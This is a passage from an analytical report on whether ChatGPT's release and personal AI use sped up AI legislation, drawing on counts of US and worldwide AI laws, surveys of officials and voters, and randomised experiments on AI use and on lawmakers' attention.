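| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
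| AI bills proposed in Congress | about 80 | 171 | 221 | – |
| AI bills that both chambers passed | – | – | 4 | – |
| US federal AI regulations | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| AI laws in US states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| National AI laws in 114 countries | more than 40 | 30 | 40 | – |

The first row counts people who testified, so one hearing with many witnesses adds as much as several hearings with few. The row on federal regulations includes executive orders, and the president's office issued 28 of the 58 in 2025. One set out a plan to promote exports of American AI. Another replaced Biden's order and told agencies to drop measures taken under it, so a rise in this count can mean that a government is removing rules.

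The count includes state laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". It therefore includes a Massachusetts law that spends $1.26 billion on the state's computer systems, of which $25 million is for AI, and it must leave out some laws on faked images that use other words. The count is also a poor measure of how much the laws require, because one strict law on frontier models counts the same as one law that sets up a study group.

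Trackers disagree mostly because they make these choices differently. For 2025, NYU's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 state AI laws, as Brennen reports, while Stanford HAI counted 150. The NYU center lists another 37 laws on data centres separately. Country totals vary much more. In its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI changed its data source and switched its coverage to the G20, a group of large economies. It now counts 25 American laws from 2016 to 2025, though its previous edition counted 27 through 2024. Russia's total fell from 20 to a handful. China has one law on the new list, because the list covers only laws passed by legislatures and China's binding AI rules come from agencies. Using the list to rank governments by how early they responded to AI would therefore put China near the bottom.

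Legislative calendars also distort the state totals. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years. These four states enacted 31 AI laws in 2025, based on the difference between the two editions' state totals. The other 46 enacted about 120, somewhat fewer than the 131 that states passed in 2024, when the four had no regular session. The apparent growth from 131 to 150 therefore comes from the calendar.

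In 2026 the legislative calendar has the opposite effect. States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, which Brennen considers slightly behind last year's pace. But the four states did not meet in 2026. If NYU's list includes about as many laws from them as Stanford HAI's does, the total for the remaining states rose from roughly 90 to 109, or by about a fifth. Brennen also notes that only 29 states had passed an AI law, down from 39, and suggests that federal preemption efforts may be one reason. The lack of a session may account for up to four of the ten states in that drop.

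A count of enacted laws also doesn't show whether they were later delayed or weakened. Colorado's broad law against discrimination by AI systems, passed in May 2024, appears in the state totals as an early response. But the state postponed the law's main duties to mid-2026, and in 2026 the legislature cut the law back severely before those duties had applied.

### Testing the launch as a cause

If ChatGPT caused these increases, the counts should depart from their earlier trend after November 2022. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings grew about 29% a year, from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022. At that rate there would have been 23 in 2023, but there were 131. The 2022 figure may be a little low because committees hold fewer hearings in election years, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Bills in Congress, already far more common than the witness counts might suggest, roughly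 doubled in 2023 and rose again in 2024.

The break is much harder to find in state laws. The state totals in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition add up to 265 laws from 2016 to 2024, including 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. That leaves 85 passed before 2023. States passed one in 2016 and fewer than ten in 2020. If no year up to 2020 had ten or more, at least 48 of the 85 date from 2021 and 2022. If states passed 16 in 2021 and 32 in 2022, and the number had kept doubling, they would have passed 64 in 2023 and 128 in 2024, close to the actual 49 and 131.

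This doesn't prove that ChatGPT had no effect on state laws, because their number might have stopped doubling without the launch. But someone who didn't know when ChatGPT appeared would have trouble guessing the date from these figures alone.

The worldwide count of national laws supports the claim even less. It peaked in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month. It fell by at least a quarter in 2023 and was still below its peak in 2024. The 2026 edition counts 11 laws for 2025, but that figure covers only the G20, so it doesn't show how the worldwide count changed.

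Part of the explanation is that parliaments are slow. Most laws passed in 2022 must have begun in 2020 or 2021, and most of those begun in response to ChatGPT couldn't have passed by the end of 2023. So the fall in 2023 isn't evidence against an eventual effect. The figures do show that parliaments were already working on AI when hardly anyone had used a chatbot, and that ChatGPT's launch did not produce a quick worldwide increase in legislation. Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024.

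Comparing states avoids some of the problems of comparing years. *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (Nonnecke, 2025), an analysis for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the number of AI laws in each state with how often people there searched Google for ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.42. With 50 states, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation that high, but the two measures share only about 18% of their variation.

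Nonnecke suggests that laws may encourage people to use AI, for instance by increasing their trust in it. A supporter of early release could take the same correlation as evidence that use encourages laws. It seems more likely that large technology industries, in states such as California, lead to both, because their employees search for AI tools and their activities give legislators something to regulate. The correlation was just as strong for Claude, at 0.45, although far fewer people used it, so search interest in any of these tools may mostly reflect the kind of state people live in. The two measures are also hard to compare, because Google adjusts search interest for the size of the state, while the number of laws is a raw total that favours states with busy legislatures. Search interest can also miss people who open the ChatGPT app every day, since they have no reason to search for it.

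Nonnecke's figures are also from a single point in time, so they can't show whether law-making increased most in the states where use grew fastest.

China is the strongest evidence that a government can act early without mass use of chatbots. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, and the Chinese search company Baidu did not open its own chatbot to everyone until 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect. Some people had reached ChatGPT indirectly or joined trials of Chinese systems, and officials could read about systems they had not tried. But the rules took effect before most Chinese citizens could legally use such chatbots. The response gap, measured from public access to application of the rules, was therefore negative.

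China also had experience regulating AI. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), it was the first country to implement detailed, binding AI rules, in 2021 and 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counts the draft on generative AI as the third in a series, after rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic content, and describes information control as a central aim of all three. That aim gives the government a reason to regulate generative AI regardless of how many people use it.

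The Chinese case also offers some support for the claim. Sheehan credits face-swapping apps, along with investigative journalism and companies' own ideas, with shaping the earlier rules. Ordinary people used those apps themselves, so hands-on use of one AI tool may have helped China prepare for the next, as advocates of iterative deployment predict. That use involved a different product, under a government that can turn a draft into a binding rule in four months.

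### Congress in December 2026

Attention to AI rose most sharply in Congress, but Congress has taken the least action. It passed 4 of the 221 AI bills proposed in 2024, or less than 2%. In 2025 it enacted a law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, it has passed no general law on frontier models.

House members became busier in 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the whole House by mid-September. The Senate was no further along. Stanciuc (2026) described three Senate proposals in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, including one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. None had a timetable for a vote.

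*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three bills as the main contenders as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would evaluate models | Main difference | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version introduced |
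| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside AI companies | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for some unintended actions of their models | Discussion draft |

The first version of the FRONTIER Act dates from 23 July 2026, when Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it had sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led that version, is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act now has any Republican support, from a single backer.

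All three bills appeared between month 44 and month 48. Chatbot use had grown throughout the previous four years, so it doesn't explain why serious drafts came together in less than five months. The timing better fits Baumgartner and Jones, who expect long quiet periods and then a rush. It would also fit a reaction to what the models of 2026 could do. Hashim and colleagues write that politicians' vague statements had turned into concrete bill text within "the past few months". Early attention may have helped by giving members and their staff three years to learn the subject. If so, the benefit was slow to arrive, and none of the bills is law yet.

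### Legal dates and the growth of capability

A law that takes effect after 32 months may be early or late, depending on how much the technology has changed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its estimate was about 36 seconds for the first ChatGPT model and about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the EU's rules on general-purpose models began to apply. The length grew roughly 230-fold in 32 months, doubling about every four months.

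At that rate, the length of tasks models could do grew about fourfold between ChatGPT's release and the date China's measures took effect. The EU postponed its high-risk rules by 16 months, long enough for task length to grow 16-fold. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act tomorrow, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and by then models could do tasks about 23 times as long as they can today.

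The gap between AI progress and legislation doesn't seem to have narrowed. METR first estimated in March 2025 that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a legislature that used to take 28 months has to finish in 16 to act within the same four doublings. California came close to that pace with SB 53, which took about a year from introduction to application, but only after a veto the year before. The EU and Colorado postponed the dates for applying their laws, and Congress hasn't set one.

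Task length in software is a crude guide to whether a rule is out of date, because some rules age faster than others. SB 53's duties, for example, apply to each new model. The SAFE AI Act is meant to address the delay directly by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. The standards and evaluations would follow later.

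## Surveys of officials and the public

Surveys can show how many officials wanted AI regulation before and after ChatGPT's launch, which matters because legislatures pass few laws their members don't want. Surveys can also show what voters want, and whether AI users want something different from non-users.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

The best before-and-after evidence on officials comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025). CivicPulse, a non-profit survey organisation, put the same questions to random samples of elected county, municipal and township officials about six months before the launch (spring 2022, 524 respondents) and six months after it (spring 2023, 504 respondents). The table shows the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI.

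| Group | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Gap between the parties | 32 points | 16 points | −16 |

The gap between the parties halved, partly because more Democrats already agreed in 2022. As a share of those who had not agreed that year, the rise was 44% among Republicans and 36% among Democrats, a much smaller difference than between the raw increases. When Hatz and colleagues controlled for age, education and other characteristics, and corrected for the large number of tests they had run, the overall rise in support was statistically significant but the narrowing of the gap was not.

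Different officials answered each year, so the surveys can't show that any one official changed their mind. If similar kinds of people replied both times, the results can show that opinion among local officials as a group moved. But some of those in office in 2022 had left by 2023, and officials who worried about AI may have been more willing to answer questions about it once it was in the news. A change in the party mix can't explain the rise, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who support regulation less.

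Hatz and colleagues asked about AI's effects, about policies and about how prepared officials felt, but not about whether officials had used AI themselves. A rough limit on the effect of their own use is still possible. By July 2023, 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center. Suppose that local officials had used it at the same rate, and that 44% of those users had not favoured regulation beforehand, as in the 2022 sample. If using ChatGPT had converted every one of them, agreement would have risen by

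0.18 × 0.44 ≈ 8 percentage points

For hands-on use to explain the full 18-point rise, about 41% of officials would have had to try ChatGPT, and all the doubters among them would have had to change their minds. That is unlikely, given that about 70% of the officials who gave their age were born in 1965 or earlier. Most of the rise probably came from exposure through news coverage, constituents or other politicians rather than from officials' own use.

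The officials' support for 15 specific policies, including data privacy rules and a tax on robots, did not change significantly. Each official saw only five of the 15, so the survey could have missed small shifts, but most of the estimated changes were close to zero. This fits Kingdon's view that attention to a problem doesn't supply a solution.

The share of officials expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues describe expectations about specific effects as stable, since no change in them was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the estimates for jobs, incomes, the economy and democracy all moved in the pessimistic direction, so it seems more likely that officials' expectations worsened somewhat.

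Across both years, 52% of the officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Most thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make such decisions in the next few years.

### State legislators before ChatGPT

Some state legislators already wanted to regulate AI before the public had a chatbot like ChatGPT to try. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. Only 129 offices, just under 2%, replied. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Legislators interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply, so the true shares may have been lower.

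The parties disagreed about how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. The sample included about 43 Democrats, so the true gap could be roughly 12 to 46 points.

A single survey can't show whether partisanship is growing. Jacobson and colleagues base that argument on case studies of state laws and on later events. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race drew Republican opposition. The shift was in the opposite direction in Colorado, where a 2021 law on AI in insurance passed on a party-line vote and a 2022 law on facial recognition won some Republican support.

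Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on mild measures was partly a "pseudo-consensus" that would not hold for stricter ones. That is a good reason for caution about the halved partisan gap among local officials, because "AI should be regulated" is a very mild proposal. Republicans were still clearly less supportive than Democrats of most of the specific policies in the local survey. The three main bills in Congress are very specific, and together they have one Republican backer.

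### Liking AI and wanting rules for it

A person can at the same time enjoy using AI, fear its effects on the country and want strict rules for it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) separates people by how much they use AI. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. Heavy users in the table had used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month, and light users had used it less often.

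| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be positive for the US over ten years | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will be negative for the US over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
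| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users are far more hopeful than non-users about AI in general, but about as likely to expect it to be bad for jobs and privacy. Their views on regulation are also close to everyone else's. The shares of heavy users and non-users who want more regulation differ by eight points, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size. Heavy users are, if anything, the least likely to say that the government has done too much, but they are more content with what it has done so far.

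A larger but less reliable survey had similar results. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults recruited online without random sampling. Of these respondents, 59% supported strict regulation and 25% supported minimal regulation. Half of all respondents were worried about AI, as were 48% of daily users.

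The case for early release assumes that people learn about AI by using it. The Rutgers researchers also tested respondents' knowledge by asking them to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. Daily use seems to add very little general knowledge about AI, though it may teach people practical things that such a test would miss, such as that a chatbot can invent its sources.

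This makes the widest recent study of opinion on AI rules harder to interpret. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulation was strong in all seven countries. It was higher among people who thought AI was risky and among those who correctly answered three factual questions about it. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made a clear difference.

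Lundgren and Tallberg don't report whether users of AI were more supportive than non-users, and the Rutgers results suggest that knowledge of AI is a poor proxy for use. In their experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals, and proposals to protect people's safety beat proposals to promote innovation by 12 percentage points. But Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the content of the proposals, not people's experience of AI. They expect preferences to change as people experience AI's effects, which is plausible, but testing this would require repeated surveys.

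### Selection into use

It is tempting to conclude from Annenberg's table that using AI makes people less afraid of it. The trouble is selection: people decide for themselves whether to use AI, and those who choose to use it differed from the others beforehand. The gap between the two groups is therefore a sum:

gap between users and non-users = effect of use + difference that would exist anyway

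Heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to be bad for the country (29% against 54%). The table is equally consistent with use having made heavy users less pessimistic or more pessimistic. If 35% of them would have been pessimistic had they never used AI, then use lowered that share by six points, and the other 19 points of the gap have other causes. If only 25% would have been, then use raised the share by four points, even though heavy users are still much less pessimistic than non-users.

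Some of the difference in opinion between chatbot users and non-users surely existed before the users started. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who don't use chatbots why they don't, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start in the next 12 months. People who distrust AI stay away from it, which would make users more favourable towards AI than non-users even if using a chatbot didn't change anyone's opinion.

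Comparing social groups in the same Pew survey, from February 2026, shows how misleading such comparisons can be.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be negative for society |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 39% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 38% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% |

Chatbot use is associated with pessimism across age groups, but with optimism when the richest group is compared with the poorest. Adults under 30 and upper-income adults use chatbots at the same rate, yet their expectations differ by 15 points. Young people may be more worried about finding a first job, and well-paid people may expect to gain from AI, whether or not they use it.

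Changes over time don't show whether using AI makes people more favourable towards it either. In a survey from June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that use has risen while views have become more negative. If use made people markedly more favourable, its spread should have reduced concern, unless something else increased concern by more. News coverage, more capable models and rising investment in AI could all have done so.

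Following the same people over time would be better. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in both spring and summer 2026, so it could compare people who took up AI between the two surveys with those who didn't, but its published tables don't include this comparison. The comparison could also mislead, because a new job might lead someone to start using AI and separately change their opinion of it. Randomised studies deal with this problem by choosing at random who uses AI.

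### Trust in the government that would write the rules

People can also want rules without trusting the government to write them. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose only slightly, from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. Over the same period, the share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

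The obvious explanation is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. The reversal seems to have come quickly. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after President Trump took office, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. Chatbot use can't explain the reversal, because 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots.

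Distrust doesn't stop people from wanting regulation. Democrats had less confidence in the regulator than Republicans did, but more of them said in Annenberg's summer survey that the government had done too little (80%, compared with 58% of Republicans). Distrust may still discourage politicians from spending time on a bill, since voters who expect the government to regulate badly may give them little credit for trying.

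Heavy use of AI might affect whom people trust on regulating it. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a poll that asked whether people would trust the judgement of their member of Congress or the head of an AI company more on AI regulation. The member of Congress led by 34% to 26% among all adults, with 40% unsure, but the company head led by 44% to 34% among daily users. Selection could again explain some of this difference, because people who trust AI companies are probably more willing to use their products every day.

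These American patterns may not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asia consistently trust their own governments to regulate AI the most, while people in Europe and North America are more sceptical. Governments may find it easier to act when their citizens trust them, regardless of what those citizens think of chatbots.

### Whether voters press officials to act

Politicians can safely ignore a majority that doesn't care much, because they also respond to salience, the weight that voters give an issue when they decide whom to support or whether to contact an official. In an invented example, 70% of voters want stricter AI rules and 2% of them would change their vote over it, while 20% oppose such rules and 10% of those would change theirs. A politician who backs the rules then gains the votes of 1.4% of the electorate and loses those of 2%. This kind of situation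 is common enough, and it could help explain why Congress has passed no general law on frontier models while about two thirds of Americans say the government has done too little.

Polls about AI rarely measure salience directly. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Voters can expect AI to matter more in politics while caring mainly about prices themselves. The off-switch question made respondents choose between two approaches, so it shows what they prefer once the subject is raised. A better test would ask voters to name the country's most important problems without mentioning AI, as agenda-setting researchers do, and then check whether AI users named AI more often than non-users.

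Many opinions on AI policy still seem loosely held. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in spring 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation, 33% of adults weren't sure, including 42% of non-users and 28% of heavy users. Use might help people form definite views, which could increase the pressure on officials even if it didn't change how many people favour regulation. But heavy users had also heard much more about AI, so news coverage could also explain the difference. The center concluded that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do", which suggests that voters were not yet pressing officials very hard.

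Data centres are the exception. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to new ones in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. Over the same four months, the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by less than three points, which could be chance. Opposition to data centres rose by 11 points among non-users and by 12 among both light and heavy users, so personal use of AI seems unrelated to the increase. People were reacting to the possibility of a data centre near their homes, or to news about such plans.

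This exposure involves no hands-on use, but it seems to have changed opinion faster than years of chatbots did. Much of the resulting pressure falls on local governments, which usually decide what a company may build on a site. In 2022 and 2023, most local officials thought they were unlikely to face decisions about AI soon.

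## Experiments on AI use and on lawmakers' attention

Adjusting poll results for known differences between AI users and non-users doesn't rule out selection bias. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) reports that Americans who used generative AI in August 2024 expected better things from AI than non-users of similar age, education, income and political ideology. But people who were already optimistic about AI may have been quicker to try it.

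Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which people use AI, because the two groups then start out the same on average. Chance will still leave some difference between the groups, but researchers can calculate how large it is likely to be.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

The most direct test so far comes from the UK. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age adults three tasks in July 2023: improving a rude and misspelt email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two texts on universal basic income were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about jobs, AI and social policy. The median participant finished in about 28 minutes.

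The table shows how many people in the group without ChatGPT agreed with each statement or thought it likely, and how the other group differed. An asterisk marks differences that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | Difference with ChatGPT, in points |
|---|---|---|
| I will lose my job because I lack technological skills or someone else has better ones | 9.2% | +0.2 |
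| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19.1% | −2.7 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8* |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5* |
| AI is a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2* |
| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3* |

In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT made people like AI more and had no clear effect on how many feared for their jobs. The researchers had predicted worse attitudes and more fear, and had registered those predictions before collecting the data.

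The experiment measured support for regulating AI only through the last statement in the table. Agreement that the government should limit "some forms" of AI fell by about eight points, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 points. A majority still agreed after using the tool. The statement is also vague, since people who agree with it might be thinking of weapons, chatbots for children, or something else.

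Support for social policy moved the other way. On a five-point scale, the ChatGPT group was 0.21 points more favourable to the government ensuring training for everyone who wants it. Almost all of this increase came from men. The group was also 0.14 points more favourable to a guaranteed job and 0.13 points more favourable to a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed, but these smaller differences could be due to chance. In the *Journal of European Public Policy* version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) emphasise support for policies that help people adapt, where their evidence is strongest.

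They suggest that people who had used ChatGPT expected to gain from AI themselves but thought others might lose. This is a reasonable guess, though they made it after their original predictions had failed, and it doesn't fit well with another of their results. When participants wrote in their own words about what matters most for AI and the labour market, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly less about job losses and retraining, and slightly more about the limits of current AI. If concern for displaced workers explained the rise in support for training, we would expect this group to have mentioned those workers more.

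Another possibility is that people were still pleased with ChatGPT for making a tedious job easier when they answered the questions about AI. Haslberger and colleagues didn't ask again a week later, so it's unknown how long the effect lasted.

All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, which was unusual at the time. The polling company YouGov had asked 34,211 people that spring and found only 5,350 with an account. Two thirds of the sample were men and nearly 80% had a degree. Only 30% used ChatGPT every week, though, and 23% said they never used it. Haslberger and colleagues expect the effect to be larger among complete novices, who would be more impressed. That may be right, but people who had been avoiding ChatGPT could have been harder to win over.

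Suppose the effect is real, lasts, and applies to everyone who takes up a chatbot. In a country where half of all adults use one, support for limits would be about four points lower than if nobody did (0.5 × 8.3). Among American local officials, support for regulating AI rose by 18 points around ChatGPT's launch. If chatbot use lowered support in the United States as it did in this experiment, something else must have raised it by much more.

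### An algorithm as the boss

People also encounter AI when a company uses it to make decisions about them. Margalit and Raviv tested this kind of exposure in a three-wave experiment published in the *British Journal of Political Science*. In February 2023 they surveyed American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. They then described two further jobs, one cataloguing texts for $1 and one rating comments for $3, which they said suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. They told each worker that either an algorithm or a member of staff had picked a job for them. In fact, the researchers had assigned the jobs at random, and the work was identical.

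A few days later, the workers received a survey that appeared to come from a different employer, on whether the government should use algorithms instead of people to make decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets parole and who receives food stamps. About 1,500 workers completed this last survey.

Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on these views, whether it gave the worker the better or the worse job. Yet almost three quarters of workers with an algorithmic boss correctly remembered having one, and workers in this group were less satisfied and put in less effort than those with a human boss. Margalit and Raviv found no effect on views immediately after the task either, so an early effect had not simply worn off by the last survey.

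Reading expert comments about AI did change the workers' views. Their job was to rate eight short comments, and Margalit and Raviv randomly assigned them comments that were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Workers who read the positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read the negative comments were 8 points less likely. Views on using AI in decisions about parole and other punishments hardly changed. Sceptics became more favourable to AI after reading positive comments, and supporters became less favourable after reading negative ones, so people weren't only picking out what they already believed.

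The lack of an effect from the algorithmic boss is fairly informative. On an index combining all the policy questions, the positive comments moved workers' views by about 0.04 points. The largest estimate for the boss was 0.01, and the upper end of its margin of error was only about 0.025. Being hired or passed over by an algorithm probably affected workers' policy views less than reading eight comments, which Margalit and Raviv had taken from a 2018 survey of experts.

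This finding is some evidence against the idea that people learn more about AI from experience than from hearing about it, but it isn't a direct test of hands-on use because the workers didn't operate any AI themselves. They also gave their views on whether the government should use AI, not on whether it should regulate the companies that sell it. Someone could want algorithms to allocate street lighting and still want strict rules for OpenAI. Margalit and Raviv think people may not connect a private encounter with an algorithm to a question about public policy. If that's also true of chatbots, hundreds of millions of people could use them every week without forming any new opinion on what the law should be, unless a journalist or politician made the connection for them.

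### Online discussions and invented politicians

Two other studies asked people about regulation before and after an encounter with AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five on a discussion site in January 2025. The groups discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, spending ten minutes on each topic. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o: a chat assistant, ready-made replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

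Before and after the discussions, participants rated on a five-point scale whether "AI should be regulated to prevent misuse and ensure ethical use". Compared with the groups without AI, the change in their answers ranged from −0.08 points for ready-made replies to +0.09 for feedback on drafts. None of the four differences was statistically significant, and their average was almost exactly zero. The chat assistant made people about 0.4 points more comfortable with AI on social media, and more inclined to think that AI-generated content was accurate, without significantly changing their support for regulation.

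That doesn't quite contradict the British result. An eight-point fall in agreement corresponds to roughly 0.2 points on a five-point scale, if answers vary by about one point around the average. The margin of error for each of the four tools was about 0.24 points, so Møller and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that size. Few people would reject their statement, too, since disagreeing with it sounds like approving of misuse.

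In the other study, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the style of the politicians, journalists and others who had appeared on it. A sample of 948 British people rated ChatGPT's answers as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real ones. The researchers then revealed which answers AI had written and asked whether this changed people's opinions of AI.

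More than 90% kept their earlier opinions. The rest tended to realise that they were less familiar with AI than they had thought, to view its use in debates more favourably, and to see more need for regulation. Of the 248 people who added a written comment, 62 mentioned a need to regulate AI, often so that others would know when it was being used. But people with strong feelings are more likely to write a comment, and 107 wrote only to confirm that their answers hadn't changed.

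The study is weak evidence on cause and effect because every participant was told the truth about the answers. Without a group that wasn't told, there is no way to know how many people would have changed an answer merely because they were asked again. Some may also have kept their first answers to seem consistent. Taken at face value, though, the results show that opinions mostly stayed the same even after a striking demonstration of what AI can do.

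The three results on regulation are compatible if people react to what they see AI do in a particular encounter. ChatGPT helped participants in the first study with their work, whereas in the last one it passed for a politician. People mostly use AI for help such as advice and writing, so everyday use may do less to make them want rules than a single convincing fake. This explanation is speculative because the studies also differed in their questions, samples and models.

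Exposure in all of these experiments was also very short compared with years of daily use. Repeated use might strengthen an effect, or people might get bored and go back to their old views. The models are old too. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* (2025) includes a warning from Haslberger and colleagues that their results reflect mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and firms use it more. Half an hour with a model that could do most of someone's job might leave a quite different impression from the same time with one that tidied up an email.

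These experiments changed what a few hundred people did while the rest of society stayed the same, and longer studies or newer models wouldn't fix that limitation. Giving ChatGPT to 504 scattered adults can't disrupt a country's schools or make parents complain to politicians. If wide use speeds up policy mainly by causing problems that institutions can't ignore, experiments on individual opinions could all show no effect even though wide use has a large one.

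### Emails to state legislators

Lawmakers are harder to recruit than the public, but researchers can send them different emails and see who responds. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes such an experiment from late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to send each of more than 7,300 American state legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after police facial recognition misidentified him. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and the rest only described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI policy.

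*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that expert information increased engagement by 28% and a story by 34%, compared with the plain description. The two increases were too similar to show that stories work better. They are also relative, so they may sound larger than they are. If 5% of offices had responded to the plain email (an invented figure), 6.4% would have responded to expert information and 6.7% to a story, which is one or two more offices in every hundred. Offices do seem to ignore most of these emails, since fewer than 2% replied to the survey that Jacobson and colleagues analysed, sent at around the same time.

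Emails about ethics drew as much interest from state legislators as emails about economic competition, in both parties. In Schiff's earlier study of tweets, the public seemed to lead Congress on the economics of AI but not on its ethics. The email results suggest that a lack of interest in ethics among legislators doesn't explain this difference, although state legislators may differ from members of Congress.

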